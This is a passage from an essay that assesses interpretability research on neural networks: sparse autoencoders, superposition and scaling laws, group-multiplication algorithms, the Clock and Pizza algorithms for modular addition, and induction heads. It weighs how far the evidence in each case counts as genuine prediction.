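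The interpretability of the features is also weaker evidence than it seems of what the network learned, because sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. An automated system that labels features and checks the labels gave the resulting features scores similar to those of features from trained networks. Even a random network turns every occurrence of a word into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a label saying so will be accurate. Such a feature reflects structure in the text rather than anything the network learned.

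The effects of features on the output provide a better test. The autoencoder learns only from activations, not from their later effects, and Bricken and colleagues planned to use this as a check. Its training does not guarantee that a feature that responds to Korean text will also make Korean words more likely to come next, and there is no reason to expect such a match in a random network. A match would still be stronger evidence for that particular feature than for the claim that thousands of features share the layer by overlapping.

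The proposal to search for features was published on a known date, but it included no precise forecast. The test applied a new method to a trained language model whose activations had not been used to build the toy model. The result probably provides more evidence about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders than about superposition. A rival account, that the features reflect patterns in the text, also predicts that many will be interpretable. Anthropic produced both studies, but other groups took up the idea independently at about the same time.

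### Overlap and the size of models

A quantitative consequence of superposition would be harder to explain by other means. Researchers have known since at least 2020 that the loss of language models falls in a regular way as the models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether overlapping features could explain this. They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others, and varied its width $m$, the number of dimensions available to store features.

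If the network stores only the $m$ most common features, its loss depends on how common the rest are. When the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width would lower the loss by only about 13%.

If the network instead stores nearly all the features in overlapping directions, most of the loss comes from interference. When feature $j$ is active, the output for feature $i$ receives a false signal proportional to the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ between their directions. The error is the square of this signal.

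The squared overlap shrinks with width for a simple geometric reason. The squares of the $m$ coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so on average each is $1/m$. The overlap of two random directions behaves like a single coordinate, so its square also averages $1/m$. Careful arrangement can hardly improve on this when there are many more features than dimensions. For $\nu$ directions, the largest overlap is at least

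$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum overlap is 0.031, and random directions typically overlap by 0.032. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss from interference, almost regardless of how common different features are. In the toy model, the loss did fall roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies. It fell faster when a few features were much more common than the others.

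Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that the squared overlaps between the tokens' output directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They fitted the models' loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The prediction was $\alpha_m = 1$, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. They also calculated 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published results for Chinchilla, an earlier series of models from DeepMind.

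Both figures are slightly below 1, by about two standard errors if that is what the ranges represent. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width cuts the part of the loss that depends on size by 47% instead of 50%. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that losses from limited depth happen to shrink at a similar rate. The prediction would then still hold, but their theory doesn't establish that the rates are similar.

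Some overlap between tokens is also unavoidable, because 50,000 tokens can't all have perpendicular directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The measurements therefore support the idea that directions are crowded together, but they don't show that the model's inner layers store abstract ideas in the same way.

The exponent is a retrodiction, because the fall in loss was already known. It is a fairly good one, since the value of 1 comes from geometry and wasn't fitted to language models. But at least one other theory, which treats the parts of a network as many noisy attempts at the same task, also predicts that loss falls as $1/m$. Liu and colleagues reply that this other theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. A new team extended the original toy model and tested it on several model families, so the people, data and method all changed. Their theory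 also suggests that training models to overlap their features more could let smaller models match larger ones. A controlled experiment on language models would test this novel prediction.

### From image networks to mice

The most distant comparison is with brains. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues described neurons in an image network that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth texture on the other. They suggested that these neurons help the network find the edges of objects, since the background of a photograph is often out of focus. A year earlier, *Zoom In*, by researchers from the same group, had stated that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in biology would be very strong evidence that different systems learn the same features. *Zoom In* also reported that some neuroscientists considered high-low frequency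 detectors a candidate for such a finding.

Ding, Tran and colleagues described something similar in a March 2023 preprint, *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*. They recorded how neurons in mice responded to many images and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. They used the network to design varied images that should all strongly excite a particular neuron, then showed them to mice to check. Some neurons responded to a region with two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain a texture shifted to any position. In natural photographs that excited these neurons, the border between the parts tended to follow the edges of objects where the fineness of detail changed.

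This procedure did not depend on knowing about the detectors in image networks, because the team was looking for any changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same. That makes the resemblance more impressive in one respect, but it also means that the experiment was not designed to test the earlier claim. The match is also loose, because the artificial neurons are defined by a difference in detail between the two sides, while the mouse neurons are defined by a difference in how much the image can vary on each side without changing the response.

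*Zoom In* is a dated public record of the remark, but it suggests only that such neurons might exist in brains. The description of the image network's neurons used no data from mice. Most theories of vision would allow for some way of detecting edges between textures, but few would have singled out this one. Different people studied the mouse visual system, which is very different from the image network, and they used an artificial network to design their images. The responses of real neurons in mice then confirmed that the designed images worked.

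## Predictions that were contradicted or narrowed

Different mechanisms can leave the same traces in a network, so researchers looking for a known mechanism may seem to find it even when the network works in another way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) encountered this problem in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which extended the account of modular addition to a large family of related tasks. Their proposed mechanism passed their tests, but within a year another team studied the same kind of network and concluded that it used a different algorithm.

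### Multiplying rearrangements

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must meet a few conditions, for example that every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The ways to rearrange a row of books also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Three books have six rearrangements, and combining any two gives one of the six. The order matters, unlike in addition. If the books start as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

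A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For instance, "do nothing" and "swap the first two" form a subgroup, because both leave the last book where it is. The cosets of this subgroup sort all six rearrangements by which book ends up last. ABC and BAC end in C, ACB and CAB end in B, and BCA and CBA end in A.

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Their network received two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and had to name the combination $ab$. They proposed that it does this with representations, which in this branch of mathematics turn each element of a group into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For five books, one such matrix is a table with a 1 wherever book $i$ moves to slot $j$ and a 0 everywhere else. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

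1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

Here $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. With the table above, the trace is the number of books that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same slot. The right answer scores 5, and an answer with two books swapped scores 3. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine that Nanda's earlier study found in the network's output, so the rotation algorithm is a special case of this one.

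The evidence looked strong. Every group has a short list of basic representations from which all others can be built, and the main network used only two of them. The sign representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation is the table above with one redundant dimension removed. The traces of these two accounted for 85% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with a combination of the two traces lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched the standard matrix for $ab$ raised the loss from near zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched $a$ and $b$ separately made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues reported similar results for seven groups and two network designs.

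### Evidence that fits two algorithms

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design for the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Instead, the input a neuron receives from each rearrangement usually takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

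One neuron, for example, checks whether book 1 ends up in slot 5. The first rearrangement puts book 1 in some slot, and the second moves the book in some slot to slot 5. If these two slots are the same, book 1 ends up in slot 5. The neuron gives the five possible slots the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement and the same values with opposite signs for the other, then adds the two values. The sum is zero only if the slots match, so a nonzero sum rules out book 1 in slot 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so detecting them takes another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of book and slot, are enough to identify the answer.

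This algorithm leads to almost all the same predictions as the matrix algorithm. If the network scores a candidate by the number of books it puts in the right slots, the right answer gets 5 and an answer with two books swapped gets 3, as with the trace. Ablation can't separate the two explanations either, because removing the matrix from the activations also removes the coset information. The entry for book $i$ and slot $j$ in the matrix for $ab$ is 1 if the book goes to that slot and 0 otherwise, which is also what the coset neurons detect.

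Stander and colleagues tested their own account with interventions on 128 networks, and most results matched their expectations. Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from zero alone and the whole group, so the coset algorithm can't work there. The interventions nevertheless had much the same effects:

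| Intervention | Accuracy, rearranging five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.9%, with lower loss |

Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement from replacing ReLU with the absolute value especially strong evidence that the network uses cosets, because the matrix algorithm does not predict it. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement more generally. ReLU of $x$ equals $(x + |x|)/2$, and the $x/2$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using $|x|$ instead therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes an accurate network more confident. A network that doesn't use cosets can pass these tests as easily as one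 that does, so passing them is weak evidence that a network uses cosets.

The better evidence for the coset account is that neurons take so few distinct values, which the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect. But this observation suggested the account in the first place, so it isn't a novel prediction.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The standard representation has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the books shuffles the arrows in the same way. (With four books, the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) Each neuron belongs to a pair of arrows, and the network needs at least one neuron for every pair. Each neuron uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. According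 to the paper's list of contributions, team member Jacob Drori predicted that the arrows would form a set of this kind.

The arrows also explain why an earlier prediction failed. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with few dimensions. A representation needs at least four dimensions to tell all 120 rearrangements apart, and two representations have exactly four, so they expected networks to choose freely between those two. But networks often learned larger representations, and they learned the standard one more often than the other four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues point out that the less common one needs at least ten arrows, and so at least 100 neurons instead of 25, while the main network had only 128 neurons. They report that ranking the representations by the minimum number of arrows each needs gives the order of how often networks had learned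 them. The frequencies were already known, but the rule has no adjustable numbers that could have been tuned to fit them.

Their main innovation was to judge an explanation by what it helps to prove about a network. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
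2. It finds the gap between the idealised network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. The explanation implies that the gap is the same for every pair of inputs, so a single run is enough.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could narrow that gap.
4. It counts the pairs for which the gap exceeds the limit. The real network must get those right.

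If the gap is 10 and the real network can narrow it by at most 6, the answer is certainly right. If that limit is 12 instead, the answer may still be right, but the program can't guarantee it. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful, but it can't make the guarantee incorrect.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, which averaged 100% accuracy when run on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The accuracy they could guarantee from their explanation averaged 50%. It was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every pair. Looking into the failures, they found that 45 of the networks did not fit their explanation, for instance because some pairs of arrows had no neuron. They had not seen this in their earlier observations because all 100 networks had neurons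 that used a single representation and were constant on cosets.

The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. This doesn't refute the explanation, because it leaves many of the network's values unspecified and the program has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues also wrote the program for this rival explanation, and they admit that some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A low guarantee may mean only that nobody has found a good proof, although a high one is strong evidence for an explanation.

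Later theoretical work still focuses on representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and analyses how representations emerge during training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for any finite group.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the symmetry of the task to predict where training would move the network's input weights. These weights have 120 dimensions, one for each rearrangement, and should move into one of two 16-dimensional subspaces, which belong to the two four-dimensional representations. After ordinary training, a median of 90.5% of the weights' squared size was in such a subspace, compared with about 13% expected by chance. When the team confined the network to the subspace from the start, the median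 time to grokking fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Moving the weights towards it during training also brought grokking forward, while an equally large move towards a random subspace barely did.

This new prediction is impressive, but it does not support the matrix algorithm over the coset algorithm. The 25 facts about which book is in which slot span the 16 dimensions of the standard representation plus one for a constant, so a network confined to that subspace has the components needed for both algorithms. The team also calculated that a network that distinguishes only odd from even rearrangements will be right on at most one pair in 60. No trained network of this kind did better, but the experiment could not have contradicted the limit because the team had already proved it mathematically.

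None of these teams recorded a dated forecast. Chughtai and colleagues took their algorithm from established mathematics, so they had little room to fit it to the network, but a rival account predicted nearly all the same results. A separate team discovered this overlap and then had a similar problem with its own interventions. The three studies that disputed the algorithm used much the same small networks, and the main change in method was the proofs. Lakatos would probably have called Wu and colleagues' revision progressive, because it led to a successful prediction about the arrows and exposed networks it could not explain.

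### Clocks and pizzas

Transformers can learn more than one algorithm even for modular addition, where the dispute began. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same attention regardless of the input. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The ordinary network seemed to add angles, as in Nanda's account, a method Zhong and colleagues named the Clock algorithm. This requires multiplying the angles' sines and cosines, which attention can do. The network with fixed attention used a simpler method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points.

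On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. For a given sum, all such averages lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which slice of the pizza a point is in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

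$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

This predicts that the network with fixed attention will make mistakes when the two numbers are opposite each other on a circle. Normally these mistakes don't show, because the network uses several circles and numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the fixed-attention network got no answers right for certain differences between the two numbers. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The fixed-attention network's overall accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

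A formula can fit a network's outputs well even when the network uses a different algorithm. For a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Clock formula accounted for 75% of the variation in the output scores, although the network was not using the Clock algorithm. The Pizza formula accounted for 99%. A researcher who knew only about the Clock algorithm might have been satisfied with 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

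Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. One-layer networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the team's strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles, and others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. The earlier account could still be right about the network it described, but it did not hold for transformers in general.

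### One description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), a group led from McGill University, have since argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the difference between clocks and pizzas is superficial. They compare both with the Chinese remainder theorem, under which a number can be found from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number is in both cosets.

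A prime modulus has no such cosets, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate ones. A neuron responds to a range of answers close together on its circle, and neurons with other frequencies respond to other ranges. The right answer is where the ranges overlap. This description covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also suggest extending it to other groups, where ordinary cosets would be a special case.

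Such a flexible description could be hard to refute, but it comes with a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

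where $n$ is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10% lead, four frequencies are enough when $n$ is 113, and six are enough when it is 1,130. (Nanda's network, with a modulus of 113, used five.) The number of frequencies in trained networks should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found that logarithmic curves fitted the numbers very closely, for both prime and composite moduli.

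The prediction is new, but it follows from the cosines in the output, which are the same as in the Clock formula. Someone who believed the network adds angles could have made the same calculation. The result supports what the accounts have in common but doesn't show that approximate cosets are a better description.

In the Clock algorithm, attention adds the two angles, so the inputs to the next neurons should trace a circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that under certain conditions these inputs must instead form a filled disc, as in the Pizza algorithm, or a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They checked this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network had the same disc as the pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. A network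 that received the two numbers side by side had a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

The two published networks still differ in other ways. In one test, Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly small changes to the two input numbers affect the output. The effects should be alike in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock algorithm. The similarity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the one with ordinary attention. A shared disc does not by itself explain this gap. The groups disagree partly about how much two networks can differ and still use the same algorithm.

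Little of this affects the earlier findings about grokking, because the progress measures depend on the waves for $a+b$ in the output, which all these accounts keep. The explanation of how the network gets from two circles to those waves has changed.

Again, none of these predictions was a dated forecast. Zhong and colleagues' prediction of errors on opposite numbers distinguished best between rival accounts, because the Clock algorithm would not produce such errors. The prediction of a disc also contradicted an established account, and the McGill group tested it on another team's networks. The prediction about the number of frequencies distinguishes less well between rival accounts. All the studies used small networks trained on the same task, so they show how easily an account of one network can fail to generalise, even to a similar network.

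### Induction heads and tasks that need more than copying

Olsson and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in general, not just copying, depends heavily on induction heads, though their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Because the weights of large models are hard to analyse, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads in those models by their behaviour on repeated sequences. This definition does not specify what the heads contribute on other kinds of text.

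The narrower claim about copying has held up fairly well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component formed 4 induction heads in one comparison, while ordinary models formed 13 to 15. One would expect this if training forms induction heads mainly for copying.

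Results for single heads are less consistent. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. Removal had a clear effect in three models but little or none in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer had as large an effect or larger. Other heads may compensate for the missing one. The result also shows that ablating a component can confirm that it matters without showing that it matters more than its neighbours.

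Many uses of in-context learning require more than copying. A few-shot test gives a model examples of a task, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", and the model must then complete "fast". The word "slow" doesn't appear in the examples, so an induction head can't copy it. Researchers have found other attention heads, called function-vector heads, that produce a compact signal for the task. Adding the signal for opposites to a prompt without examples can make a model give opposites.

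Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models that included the Pythia and GPT-2 families. They found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The two kinds are distinct, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. Simply ablating the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function-vector signal, and the resulting damage would look like evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads.

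*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests models on combinations shown in the prompt, which they can copy, and on new ones. Silencing the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model lowered accuracy on the shown combinations from 66% to 26% in one comparison and from 81% to 56% in another. On the new combinations, accuracy rose slightly, from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%. The heads clearly matter for copying. The evidence that they don't matter for anything else is weaker, because accuracy on the new combinations was already too low to fall much.

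The same paper followed OLMo-2-7B through training. The direct contribution of the heads that favoured the copied answer peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and had fallen below 0.10 by 336 billion. This suggests that copying can dominate early in training and matter less later. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that small transformers that had to infer a task from examples learned in several phases, each with a different circuit, instead of through the single change that Olsson and colleagues had described.

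Defenders of the 2022 claim can reply that these studies measure something else, so both findings could be true of the same large model. The 2022 score compared early and late tokens of ordinary text, which repeats names and phrases, so copying could account for much of the improvement on later tokens even if it contributes little to few-shot tasks. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim, which explicitly covered more than literal copying. It also yields no new prediction on its own, so Lakatos would not have counted it as progress.

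Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. They suggest a revised view, in which induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If induction is a necessary step, this view predicts that models that can't learn to copy will also struggle with few-shot tasks.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that it is difficult to prevent a model from learning to copy. When the weights of induction heads were reset, the model formed more of these heads than usual. A penalty on the induction attention pattern lowered the heads' induction scores, but in some runs the model still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions, so a low induction score doesn't prove that a model cannot copy.

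The successful method left tokens that copying could predict out of the training loss. Models trained this way copied much less but did about as well as ordinary models on tasks whose answers were not in the text. This is evidence against induction being a necessary step. The models still formed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result doesn't rule out that a little induction helps.

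The broad claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning was published in 2022, and most of the evidence against it comes from other groups using new models and different measures. The claim did not specify how much of in-context learning induction heads should explain, or on which tasks. For large models, the timing evidence is still open to the objection that a common cause produced both induction heads and in-context learning, and function-vector heads explain the few-shot results better. The narrower claim that induction heads copy, and that copying is one important source of in-context learning, is well supported.
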